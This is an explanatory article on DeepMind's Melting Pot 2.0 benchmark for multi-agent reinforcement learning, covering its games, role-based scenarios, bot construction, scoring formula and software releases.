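# Melting Pot 2.0: DeepMind's 2022 test suite for cooperation with unfamiliar partners

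## What Melting Pot tests and what the 2022 release replaced

Melting Pot is an open-source suite of small multi-player games for testing whether AI agents can deal with partners and opponents they never met in training. The AI laboratory DeepMind released the first version in July 2021. In November 2022, its researchers replaced all of the suite's content with version 2.0. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a technical report that documents the new version for users.

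The suite belongs to the field of multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. When several agents learn in the same world, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and they keep adjusting to one another.

Agents that practise only among themselves can adapt so closely to one another's habits that they fail with anyone else. Their training scores don't reveal this problem, because in training they meet only the players whose habits they have learned. Agapiou and colleagues warn that failing to test for it risks "fooling ourselves into thinking we have made progress".

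In other branches of machine learning, researchers guard against the same error by testing on held-out data, such as pictures that were not used to train an image classifier. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), who introduced the suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, knew of no multi-agent benchmark with held-out testing as its main aim. One obstacle was labour, because building a new test environment for a learning agent takes about as much work as making a new computer game, whereas a new test image only needs a label.

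An agent's fellow players are part of its environment, so when they change, the agent faces a new task, even on the same map and under the same rules. The researchers could therefore get several tests from one game by training several groups of players for it and keeping those groups away from the agents until the test.

### The games

Each game is a partially observable Markov game. At every step each player picks an action, and the current state and all the players' actions determine each player's reward and the odds of what happens next. Players see only part of the state. In most games of version 2.0, an agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, reaching nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels. Agents are not told the rules and have to discover them by playing.

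The games differ in how far the players' interests agree. The suite includes purely competitive games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and purely cooperative games, in which all players share one reward. Most of the games have mixed motives, in which the players can gain by working together but each may also be tempted, or find it safer, not to cooperate.

Coop Mining, one of the games in version 2.0, is a simple case. Six players walk around a map where two kinds of ore appear. Any player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives two players a reward of 8 each, but only if exactly two players mine the same piece within three time steps. A player who tries for gold without help gets nothing and loses time it could have spent mining iron. Agapiou and colleagues compare the game to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs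 a companion to catch a stag.

### How a test works

The map, the ore and the mining rules of Coop Mining make up the *substrate*, the game world without its players. The trained agents under test are the *focal population*. They practise on the substrate with one another for as long as the researchers like. For the test, the researchers fill some of the six player slots with *bots*, which are players from a *background population* that the focal population meets only at test time. Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a substrate, a background population and a fixed split of the slots between focal agents and bots.

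In one Coop Mining scenario, five focal agents share the map with a single bot that mines only gold. This is a *resident mode* scenario because focal agents outnumber bots. At least one focal agent should team up with the bot. Another scenario is in *visitor mode* because it puts a single focal agent among five bots, all of which mine only iron. The focal agent should mine iron and ignore gold, since no bot will help it mine gold. In a third scenario, four of the five bots mine iron and one mines gold, so the focal agent has to watch the bots to find the one useful partner, then stay close to it.

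No fixed strategy does well in all of these scenarios. Agents that trained among eager gold miners may earn high rewards in training, then wait beside a piece of gold when they meet bots that ignore it. Agents that learned to mine only iron will miss the chance to mine gold with the gold-mining bot.

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car maker to explain why both modes are needed. The company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival models or will soon make up most of the traffic, so it needs cars that cope in either case. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can pick up the conventions of an established group. Resident mode usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives the arrival of a few outsiders.

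Testing is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agents have no practice with the background population of bots and do no learning during the test. In training, they have unlimited access to the substrate. An agent can still react to what it sees within an episode, because its policy (its rule for choosing actions) depends on all its observations and actions so far. An agent with a good policy can therefore recognise an unhelpful partner and change its behaviour.

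The protocol leaves nearly everything else about training open. Researchers can use any multi-agent population learning algorithm (MAPLA), the paper's term for a procedure that turns access to a substrate into a population of agents. They may even let agents see other players' rewards and observations during training, although agents that come to rely on this information will do badly in the test, where it is missing. The only firm rule is that researchers may not train agents on the test scenarios. Since those scenarios are public, compliance depends on the honesty of the people who report scores.

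The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the mean total reward of the focal players in a scenario. The definition comes from Leibo and colleagues. In simpler notation than theirs, the score for a scenario with $m$ focal players is:

$$\text{focal per-capita return} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_m}{m}\right]$$

Here $G_1$ is the total reward the first focal player collects in an episode, $G_2$ is the second focal player's total, and so on. The sum excludes the bots' rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random events within the game and the random choice of players. Each focal slot gets a policy drawn at random from the focal population, and each bot's slot gets one from the background population.

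In the Coop Mining scenario with one gold-mining bot, $m$ is 5. Suppose the five focal agents earn 40, 40, 24, 20 and 16. Their per-capita return is 140 divided by 5, or 28, whatever the bot earns, so doing well at the bot's expense doesn't lower their score. The mean also doesn't reflect how the focal agents divide the reward. Agapiou and colleagues note that in a game where a few players can shut the rest out of rooms full of apples, agents that learned to take turns instead would get no extra credit for fairness.

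The test fills each focal slot with an independent draw from the focal population, so a training procedure cannot rely on a fixed team. If half of a population learned only to start on a piece of gold and the other half only to finish the job, a test might draw only starters. Leibo and colleagues penalise this specialisation on purpose because they want generalists that divide the work among themselves once play has begun.

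### The 2021 version and its limits

DeepMind's announcement of the first version, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), listed 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. Their conference paper gives "over 80" scenarios. The games took two to sixteen players, and most took about eight. They covered pure competition, pure common interest, team contests, and many kinds of mixed motive, such as shared resources that players can exhaust and public goods that nobody wants to contribute to.

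The first version also had a third kind of test, called universalisation, which used no bots. The testers drew one policy from the focal population and put copies of it in every slot to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Leibo and colleagues conceded that this need not measure generalisation, because researchers could easily build it into training, but they kept it as a way to diagnose failures. The current description of the suite in Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* code repository no longer lists universalisation among its aims.

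The DeepMind team wrote in 2021 that the first version left out turn-based games, games involving physics, and communication and language, which they described as the largest area of existing research they had omitted. *Melting Pot 2.0* adds that the first version fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same set of possible observations and the same set of actions. The first version therefore could not fully support a game such as Daycare, new in 2.0, where a parent can pick fruit from trees that a child cannot reach. Version 2.0 removes this restriction by giving each player slot a role.

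Comparing the two versions' games suggests other gaps in the 2021 suite, though these inferences carry less weight than the limits the authors stated. The 2021 suite had few two-player games with a partner that adapts. Its versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, two standard models of conflict between individual and joint interest, each put eight players in one arena, which makes it hard to tell how an agent responds to a particular partner. Version 2.0 adds repeated two-player forms of several such games. It also adds Coins, in which some of the bots punish a partner that takes coins of the wrong colour and later forgive it. The 2021 suite also covered a narrower range of situations, and version 2.0 added barter between fruit farmers, gift exchange, and predators hunting prey.

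### What came out in November 2022

The release consisted of a report and a new version of the code. According to Google DeepMind's *Changelog*, version 2.0.0, dated 25 November 2022, replaced every substrate, scenario and bot from the first version. The new suite kept some names, including Clean Up, a game about keeping a shared river clean, and the three Commons Harvest games, in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many. But Clean Up scores from 2021 and 2023 can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests with different bots. Measuring progress between the two versions requires running both the old and the new algorithm on the same version.

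Agapiou and colleagues said the new suite had over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and believed it was the largest open-source benchmark of its kind. The repository puts the number of scenarios at over 256. The October 2023 edition of the report describes 49 substrates, slightly fewer than claimed. The comparison with 2021 still holds, since the new suite has more than twice as many substrates (49, up from 21) and just over three times as many scenarios (256, up from 85).

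The October 2023 edition, the report's sixth, cites research from that year, so its descriptions of games and results may include revisions made after the original release.

### Software and maintenance

The games run on DeepMind Lab2D, an engine for two-dimensional grid worlds. The code is free to use, change and redistribute under the Apache 2.0 licence. Before version 2.0.0 came out, the maintainers promised to keep the old games working until then and advised users who wanted to avoid disruption to stay on version 1.0.4. That version, from August 2022, is still in the repository, so researchers can repeat experiments on the original suite.

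Later releases made smaller changes. Version 2.1.0, in December 2022, added the substrate Hidden Agenda and changed the scenarios to draw fresh bots at the start of each episode. Version 2.2.0, in July 2023, made the suite installable with a single Python package manager command and added evaluation tools. Agapiou and colleagues wanted standard evaluation scripts so that other researchers could pool and reanalyse published results, as in medical meta-analyses. The repository also includes example training scripts, with a warning that they are not a guide to scoring well.

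Version 2.3.0, released in June 2024, added the scenarios from a 2023 public contest. Two were faulty. One Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot, and one scenario in Territory, a game about claiming land, duplicated another. Version 2.4.0, released in December 2024, corrected the Clean Up scenario and deleted the duplicate. Comparing scores within the 2.x series therefore requires knowing which release produced them.

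Google DeepMind states in the repository that it plans to maintain and extend the suite, and that Melting Pot is not an officially supported Google product. Since 2024 there has been some upkeep and little growth. The newest version on Google DeepMind's *Releases* page was still 2.4.0 in April 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, counted 44 proposed code changes in the year to August 2025, 43 of them from automated accounts. Judging by the labels on Ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot* page, such proposals nearly always update other software the suite depends on. The only trace of activity in 2026 is an entry in a software directory, MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), which lists the repository as last active on 9 April. That could be another automated update.

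## Roles: how players with different abilities entered the tests

Version 2.0 gives each player slot a *role* so that games can include players with different abilities. Roles changed how researchers build games, train agents and fill the slots in a test.

### From roles to scenarios

Each substrate has a set of allowed roles. A *role configuration*, written $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$, lists one role for each of the $n$ slots. In the formal definition, the role $r_i$ determines what the player in slot $i$ can observe and which actions it can take. In several games, the role also determines what the player earns. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game with sixteen players, each player earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other berry. By default, eight players have a role that favours red berries and eight have one that favours green.

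A *substrate factory*, written $F(\mathbf{r})$, is a function that takes a role configuration and returns a game for those players. The length of the configuration sets the number of players, within limits that depend on the factory. The trading game Fruit Market has one test with sixteen farmers and another with twelve, and the same factory can build the game for both. According to Google DeepMind's changelog, researchers using the software have to specify the roles when they build a game.

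During training, researchers can use the factory freely and train agents for every role it supports. They then submit a focal population *conditioned on role*, meaning it has a separate pool of policies for each role. A population for Daycare, a game with a parent and a child, needs at least one policy for the parent and one for the child.

A scenario combines the factory with a particular role configuration, a number of focal slots and a background population. If the first $m$ slots are focal, the rule for filling the slots is:

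$$\pi_i \sim f_F(\cdot \mid r_i) \ \text{ for } i \le m, \qquad \pi_i \sim g_F(\cdot \mid r_i) \ \text{ for } i > m$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy in slot $i$, $f_F$ is the focal population and $g_F$ is the background population. $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", and the vertical bar means "given the role". A slot for a parent therefore always gets a policy trained as a parent, whether that policy comes from the focal or the background population. The score is still the focal per-capita return.

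The factory is available in training, but the protocol treats the role configuration and the bots as unknown until the test, so focal agents may face an unfamiliar mix of roles as well as unfamiliar players.

### Specialists between roles, generalists within them

In most substrates, Agapiou and colleagues' own experiments trained one agent for each slot in the game's default role configuration. For each training episode, they shuffled the order of the roles and filled each slot with an agent that had the matching role, using no agent twice in the same episode. Each agent kept the same role throughout training.

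At test time, Melting Pot 2.0 drew the focal agents for each role from that role's pool with replacement, so one agent could control several players in the same episode while another controlled none.

In the 2021 version, any focal agent could be assigned to any player slot, so the deliberate penalty on specialisation applied across the whole game. Version 2.0 samples focal agents separately for each role, so an agent trained as a predator never has to play as prey. Agents can now specialise in one role without penalty, but specialising further within that role is still risky.

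One of the predator-prey games, Orchard, shows the size of that risk. In one scenario, five focal predators have to guard two escape routes from a safe area. Most should wait on the way to the apples, and at least one should guard the acorns. Suppose a training run produces five predators and only one has learned to guard the acorns. Each of the five draws misses that predator with probability 4/5, so the team has no acorn guard with probability $(4/5)^5$, or about 33%. Other teams have two or more acorn guards and too few predators on the apple route. A population does better if every predator can see which route is open and go there.

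The 2021 universalisation test filled the map with copies of a single agent. It revealed this kind of specialisation in a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with the OPRE algorithm did well in training and in the other scenarios but scored poorly in this test. Leibo and colleagues concluded that some of the agents had learned specialised policies that relied on others behaving in a particular way. The 2.0 report describes only resident and visitor modes.

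### What roles add to unequal preferences

The 2021 suite already had some players with conflicting tastes. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, a standard problem in game theory, two players gain by making the same choice, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The game put half of the players on each side at the start of an episode, and a focal agent had to cope with either side.

Version 2.0 kept the payoffs and turned the two sides into roles, "Bach fan" and "Stravinsky fan". Researchers can train separate agents for each role, and a scenario can specify which role the focal agents take. More significantly, players in different roles can differ in what they see and do, unlike the two sides in the 2021 game.

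Bach or Stravinsky is one of several substrates with "in the Matrix" in their names. Each builds on a matrix game, in which two players each choose an option and a table gives the payoffs for every pair of choices. Players in these substrates choose by walking around and collecting resources. Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced this mechanic in *Options as responses* (2019), using a form of rock, paper, scissors. In that version, two players gathered resources for up to 500 steps, and the first tag ended the episode and triggered the scoring.

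In version 2.0, a player starts an interaction by hitting another with a beam. The game then converts each player's inventory into a *mixed strategy*, a set of probabilities for choosing the options. If a player holds $\rho_i$ units of resource $i$, the probability of option $i$ is that resource's share of the inventory:

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_K}$$

$K$ is the number of resource types. Each player gets the average payoff that the two mixed strategies would produce. Players start with one unit of every resource, so collecting more of one type commits them more strongly to that option but never completely. They can see their own inventory but not anyone else's, so an agent has to watch what its partner picks up to find out what the partner is about to play.

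The payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky are as follows, with the Bach fan's first in each pair:

| | Stravinsky fan plays Bach | Stravinsky fan plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan plays Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan plays Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose that the Bach fan holds six Bach resources and one Stravinsky resource, written (6, 1), and the Stravinsky fan holds (1, 4). The chance that both play Bach is 6/7 × 1/5, or 6/35. The chance that both play Stravinsky is 1/7 × 4/5, or 4/35. In the remaining 25/35 of cases they mismatch and get nothing. Their rewards are:

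$$\text{Bach fan: } 3 \times \tfrac{6}{35} + 2 \times \tfrac{4}{35} = \tfrac{26}{35} \approx 0.74$$

$$\text{Stravinsky fan: } 2 \times \tfrac{6}{35} + 3 \times \tfrac{4}{35} = \tfrac{24}{35} \approx 0.69$$

If the Bach fan yields and also collects (1, 4), the chance that both play Stravinsky rises to 16/25, and the chance that both play Bach is 1/25. The Bach fan now gets 1.4 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2.0. Yielding nearly doubles the Bach fan's reward but nearly triples the other player's. The game is meant to create this tension between group reward and fairness.

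Whether the focal agent should yield depends on its partner, and the scenarios vary the partner while keeping the agent's role fixed. In the two-player version, a Bach fan should yield to a bot that always plays Stravinsky, keep playing Bach with a bot that copies the agent's last choice, and take turns with a bot that switches after every interaction. Other scenarios pair a Stravinsky fan with a bot that always plays Bach or with a copying bot.

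Agents in version 2.0 also have more chances to work out what a partner is doing. After an interaction, both players leave the map and restart with fresh inventories. They return after 50 steps in the eight-player "Arena" games and after 5 steps in the two-player "Repeated" games, where trained agents usually have more than 50 interactions per episode. In most of the 2021 games in this family, the player with the smaller reward stayed out for 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, which typically left time for about four rounds.

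### Daycare

Daycare gives its two players different bodies and different blind spots. Red and yellow fruit both grow on trees and on shrubs.

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| **Can harvest from** | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only |
| **Can eat** | Both kinds of fruit | One kind |
| **Cannot tell apart** | Red and yellow fruit | Trees and shrubs |

The child knows which fruit it can eat but may be unable to reach it. The parent can reach everything but cannot see which fruit the child needs. They have no language, so the child has to communicate by trying to pick a particular fruit.

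If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps. During that time, the parent gets no reward for eating, so it has a selfish reason to help the child, although helping takes time the parent could spend eating. Both players can always see how long it has been since the child last ate.

Agapiou and colleagues compare Daycare to an *assistance game*, a model from AI safety research in which one player helps another whose preferences it doesn't know. In the standard model both players receive the same reward, while in Daycare their rewards are only closely linked.

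Two of the four scenarios test a focal child and two test a focal parent:

- **Child with a helpful parent.** The bot follows the child, picks the fruit that the child tried to harvest and drops it for the child. The focal child should notice this and point to the right fruit.
- **Child with an unhelpful parent.** The bot only feeds itself, even though tantrums cost it reward. The focal child should stop expecting help, learn which plants are shrubs from how easily they give fruit, and plan a route between them.
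- **Parent with a persistent child.** The bot keeps trying for the fruit it wants. At a tree it is likely to stay stuck until the parent comes or a tantrum begins, so the focal parent should watch for this and step in.
- **Parent with an independent child.** The bot gives up on a plant after a few failures and tries elsewhere. The focal parent can mostly look after itself and help only when a tantrum is close.

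The pairs are hard because the right response to one bot is wasteful with the other. If an agent playing the child points at a tree and waits, it will do well with the helpful parent but go hungry with the unhelpful one. The agent has to find out during the episode which kind of partner it has.

### Fruit Market

Fruit Market has two roles, apple farmer and banana farmer. Apple farmers are more likely to succeed at harvesting apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. Each farmer could live on its own produce, but both kinds do better if they harvest the fruit they are good at harvesting and trade.

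A player makes an offer with an action such as "I offer two apples for one banana". The exchange happens if another player nearby makes the matching offer, one banana for two apples, and both have enough fruit. Players lose stamina if their hunger meter runs out, and they lose a little whenever they cross one of the map's three rings of water.

Johanson and colleagues first described the trading rules in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agents at first slowly produced both kinds of fruit for themselves, and only later learned to trade. Self-sufficiency is easy to discover because it needs no partner, whereas an offer to trade earns nothing until another agent makes a matching one.

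In two scenarios, eight focal farmers of one kind meet eight bots of the other kind, so neither resident nor visitor mode applies. The focal farmers have to find a price that the bots will accept. In the other two, a single focal farmer joins eleven bots that trade at an established price. A farmer that keeps to the price it learned in training may find no buyers, even if it harvests well.

Once players start trading, other strategies become possible. If prices differ across the map, a farmer could earn a living as a merchant by buying fruit where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

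### Predator-Prey

In the four Predator-Prey substrates, the roles have opposed goals. Predators get reward by eating prey. Prey eat apples, which are worth 1, and acorns, which are worth 18 but take a long time to eat. Prey cannot move while eating, so they risk being caught if they eat an acorn in the open.

Predators also have a higher top speed than prey but tire sooner. A coloured bar above each player shows everyone its remaining stamina. Only prey can enter tall grass, although a predator can reach one square into it.

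Prey can protect one another by staying together. A predator's attack on one of them fails if the other prey within a radius of 3 outnumber the predators within that radius. Prey that are eating an acorn don't count. For example, a prey with three companions nearby is safe from two predators until one of the companions starts eating an acorn. Prey are still tempted to leave the group, because a player on its own is more likely to be first to any food it finds.

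Predators face a similar temptation. They can eat one another, which brings no reward but removes a competitor. In Alley Hunt, a maze with many dead ends, five focal predators have to stop eight prey from escaping through a narrow passage. Eating a rival leaves fewer predators to block the passage.

Because predator and prey are separate roles, the scenarios can test either one. In the Open map, ten focal prey may face three predator bots, or three focal predators may hunt ten prey bots. Other scenarios put one focal agent among bots of both roles, so its allies and opponents are all unfamiliar. The prey bots graze in the open in some of these tests and carry acorns back to the grass to eat safely in others, where a predator that has learned to chase herds has to hunt differently.

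### Hidden Agenda

Hidden Agenda, added in version 2.1.0, resembles party games such as Mafia, in which most players don't know who is on their side. Four *crewmates* try to collect 32 gems and deliver them to the middle of the map, carrying at most two at a time. One *impostor* tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the episode.

The impostor knows everyone's role, while the crewmates know only their own and have to infer who the impostor is from how the others behave. Every 200 steps, or as soon as another player sees the impostor fire and escapes the beam, all players move to a voting room. They vote for 25 steps, during which they can see one another's votes and change their own. A simple majority at the end removes a player. The crewmates win by delivering the gems or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is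 still active. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw.

The game first appeared in a separate study, *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), which trained four crewmates and an impostor together, with each agent always in the same role. During training, but not during play, the study used the hidden roles to help the agents learn to predict who was who. Ten training runs with the same settings settled into different patterns. The impostor won mainly by freezing crewmates in five, and the crewmates won mainly by voting in three and by finishing their task in two. Once one team won quickly, the other got too little feedback to learn a counter-strategy, so a crewmate from an impostor-dominated run may have had little useful practice at voting. Without the extra training signals, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs.

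Melting Pot has three scenarios for the game. In the first, focal crewmates face an impostor bot that attacks at the first opportunity and does little to avoid witnesses. In the second, a focal impostor faces crewmate bots that run when chased but are poor at identifying the impostor. In the third, two focal crewmates and two crewmate bots face an impostor bot, so the focal agents have to decide which unfamiliar players to trust.

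### Other new substrates

Version 2.0 also added these games, among others:

- **Gift Refinements:** A player can eat a token for a reward of 1 or give it away, in which case it becomes three tokens. This can happen twice, turning one token into nine, but the giver profits only if the other player gives something back.
- **Externality Mushrooms:** A red mushroom pays 1 to the player who eats it. A green one pays 2, split among everyone, and a blue one pays 3, split among everyone except the eater.
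- **Factory of the Commons:** Three players share a limited stock of blue cubes. One kind of machine turns a cube into an apple and a new cube, while another turns it into two apples and uses up the cube.
- **Territory: Inside Out:** Five players claim walls in a maze that changes every episode, so they have to settle their borders afresh each time.
- **Chemistry: Three Metabolic Cycles:** Players carry molecules to keep three reaction cycles running. The most rewarding cycle uses energy fastest, and by-products of the other two can replace that energy.
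- **Boat Race:** Players pair up to row across a river.

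## How the unfamiliar partners were built and what they demand

Melting Pot's designers made most of the bots by reinforcement learning, the same method that produces the agents under test, but they knew how they wanted each bot to behave and could change its rewards to get that behaviour. Leibo and colleagues described the process in three steps in 2021. Version 2.0 kept these methods, and the organisers of a 2023 public contest followed the same steps (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, *Melting Pot Contest*, 2024).

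### Three steps to a bot

The designer decides what the bot should do, then looks for matching events in the game. A substrate registers events such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player with a beam, and an event can depend on who was involved and where it happened. The designer can therefore reward a bot directly for mining gold or planting green berries. This makes the bot's task much easier than that of a focal agent, which has to work out what to do from images and the game's own rewards.

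The second step is training. A bot can also adapt too closely to its training partners, which is a problem because it will later play with focal agents it has never met. To reduce this risk, the designers included some training partners that were likely to behave like future focal agents. For Running with Scissors, the suite's version of rock, paper, scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three options alongside "free" bots that received only the game's real reward. The free bots typically didn't appear in the final scenarios.

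In the third step, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which the new bot plays with other bots, usually a mix of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They reject any bot that fails to pursue the event they rewarded. This check shows that a bot does what it was trained to do, but not that it plays like a person.

Some bots took less work to build, and a few simply stand still. For the berry-planting game Allelopathic Harvest, the designers picked bots from a larger set because they happened to plant more berries of one colour. The semi-skilled partners in Collaborative Cooking are copies of the skilled ones, saved earlier in training.

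### Shaping a bot directly or through its company

Commons Harvest has both peaceful and aggressive bots. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple. The chance per step that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples are left within two squares: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. Players who strip a patch therefore destroy it permanently. A lone player would have no reason to take the last apple until the episode was nearly over, but in a group, each player is tempted to take it before somebody else does.

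To make *pacifist* bots, the designers penalized firing the zapping beam during training. This penalty was a pseudoreward, an extra reward that is absent from the real game. The bots learned never to zap, but they still overharvested, as self-interested agents in this game usually do.

The aggressive bots trained alongside other bots that got a pseudoreward for zapping. They got none themselves, but they became quick to zap and good at dodging. In the open version of the game, two bots of either kind join five focal agents. The focal agents should spare the patches and zap any bot that comes too close, which is harder when the bots are aggressive.

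Agapiou and colleagues used the same indirect method in Territory, where players claim walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and each dry wall then has a 1% chance per step of rewarding its owner. Two zaps destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode. The team wanted bots that fought hard but still played for the real reward. A bot with a bonus for zapping might chase players and neglect the walls, so they gave the bonus to the bots' training partners instead. Bots trained this way often invade their neighbours' land.

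In Territory: Rooms, a single focal agent may have to defend itself against eight of these aggressors. For the 2021 version, Leibo and colleagues suggested that it was often better to wait until the bots had fought one another and then claim the eliminated bots' land.

Pseudorewards also helped the designers test for an ability they didn't know how to train. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, a room full of apples has two entrances. Two players must guard one each and trust each other not to overharvest. Agents rarely learned to do this, so the designers had no trustworthy agents to use as partners. But they knew that agents could learn to defend a room with one entrance and harvest it sustainably, so they penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the two-entrance room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, guard the entrance on their own side and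 harvest the apples there sustainably. A focal agent can rely on such a bot as a partner, even though the bot has no general grasp of trust.

### Puppets

A single reward may not be enough when a bot's behaviour should depend on what others do, as with a player that cleans a river only while others are cleaning it. For these cases the designers built *puppets*, which combine a neural network that can follow several goals with a short hand-written script that selects which goal to follow. Version 2.0 kept this 2021 design almost unchanged.

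Each goal corresponds to an event in the game. The network receives the goal as a vector $g$, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current goal. It converts $g$ into a learned list of numbers, the embedding $e(g)$, and feeds this into its memory module along with what it has extracted from the image. It then produces several policies and averages them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z \, \pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(e(g))$$

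Here $x$ is the bot's observation, $a$ is an action, and $\pi_z(a \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $z$ gives to that action. The softmax function turns the numbers in the embedding into positive weights $\alpha_z$ that add up to 1. Suppose the goal "clean" gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two policies, which fire the cleaning beam with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05. The puppet then fires it with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545. Because the network learns the weights and the designers don't assign a policy to each goal, different goals can share skills such as walking to the river.

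During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the network earns reward for following the current one. This prepares it to change course at any moment. In a test, the script chooses the goals with rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". In the river example, the script could select "clean" when enough other players are cleaning and "eat" otherwise. The network controls movement and aiming.

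### Clean Up

Clean Up has seven players, who earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. Players can remove pollution only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player earns more by collecting apples while others clean. Players can also zap one another out of the game for 50 steps.

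The nine scenarios use different bots, and the best response changes with them:

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What the focal agents should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 4 | Clean and rarely eat | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| **1** | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably together |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | Alternate 200 steps of cleaning with 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat |
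| **3** | 3 | 4 | The same, but eat first | The same, without retaliating early on |
| **4** | 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two others do | Get the bot started and clean beside it |
| **5** | 5 | 2 | Clean if at least three others do | Have three agents clean to start the bots |
| **6** | 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least three others do | Have three agents clean, then keep at least one beside the bot |
| **7** | 2 | 5 | Clean if at least three others do | Start the bots once, then eat |
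| **8** | 6 | 1 | Cleans for at least 200 steps, then only if others do | Clean enough to keep the bot going |

Agents that always do their share of the cleaning waste time in scenario 0. In scenario 1, agents that leave the cleaning to others get nothing, so the four focal agents should all clean at the same time. Apples then grow so fast that the three free riders can't eat them all before the cleaners return.

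Scenarios 2 and 3 differ only in who seems selfish at first. In scenario 3, the focal agents spend 200 steps with four bots that only eat. The bots then start cleaning whatever the agents do, but agents that responded to the eating by punishing the bots or refusing to clean will do badly.

The bots in scenarios 4 to 8 are *reciprocators*, which help clean the river if others do. Apples grow best when two players clean at the same time, so Agapiou and colleagues recommend keeping a focal agent in the river beside a single reciprocator. In the 2021 version of scenario 6, the bot needed only two others to be cleaning before it joined them. This caused problems for agents that had learned to return to the orchard whenever more than two players were cleaning. If one of the two focal cleaners left, the bot left too, and the number of cleaners fell from three to one.

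Scenarios 0 to 6 follow the 2021 designs, with turns of 200 steps instead of 250 and reciprocators that each wait for one more cleaner than before. Scenarios 7 and 8 are new. The published description of scenario 7 contradicts itself, because it requires at least three focal agents to clean at the start but only two are present. Two would have been enough for the equivalent 2021 bots.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

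The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the "in the Matrix" games, in which players choose an option by collecting resources. A focal agent meets the same partner more than 50 times in a typical episode. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

The ten scenarios include partners that always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate until the focal agent defects once and then defect for the rest of the episode. Another partner plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last choice.

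The table below compares three strategies over 50 interactions with each of these partners. For illustration, it assumes that players either cooperate or defect completely in each interaction. In the real game, players' inventories always mix the two options, so scores would differ. The conditional cooperator in the table also plays tit-for-tat.

| Focal agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner never forgives | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Average |
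|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 250 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 102 |
| **Always cooperate** | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 112.5 |
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 150 | 49 | 150 | 150 | 124.75 |

Always defecting earns 5 in the first interaction with the unforgiving partner and 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 54. The conditional cooperator loses 1 point against the defector because it cooperates once before learning that its partner defects, but the other three partners keep cooperating with it.

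This ranking, and so which behaviour counts as skilful, depends on the partners and payoffs the designers chose. Without the tit-for-tat partner, always defecting averages 118, slightly ahead of conditional cooperation at 116.3. With the remaining three partners and the 2021 suite's reward of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, conditional cooperation would lead by 116.3 to 101.

An agent could do better by exploiting only the partner that always cooperates, but that partner and the unforgiving one behave identically until the agent defects. Defecting in the second interaction to test the partner gains the agent at most 98 points if the partner always cooperates and loses it at least 94 if the partner is unforgiving, and Agapiou and colleagues advise against it.

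Other scenarios require more than tit-for-tat. One partner plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects for no reason. If the focal agent copies every defection, the two can end up taking turns defecting, which earns each an average of 2.5 per interaction instead of 3. The focal agent has to forgive some defections to restore cooperation. Another partner defects until the focal agent punishes it, then switches to tit-for-tat, so the agent should retaliate first and cooperate afterwards.

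### Choosing a partner

In games with more players, an agent can also choose whom to work with. In Boat Race, six players cross a river in pairs eight times to reach apples on the other side. They have 75 steps to choose partners before each race and 225 steps to cross. If both players *paddle*, the boat advances one place every three steps. If either *flails*, the boat has a 10% chance of advancing at each step, and a partner who paddles while the other flails is penalised 0.5.

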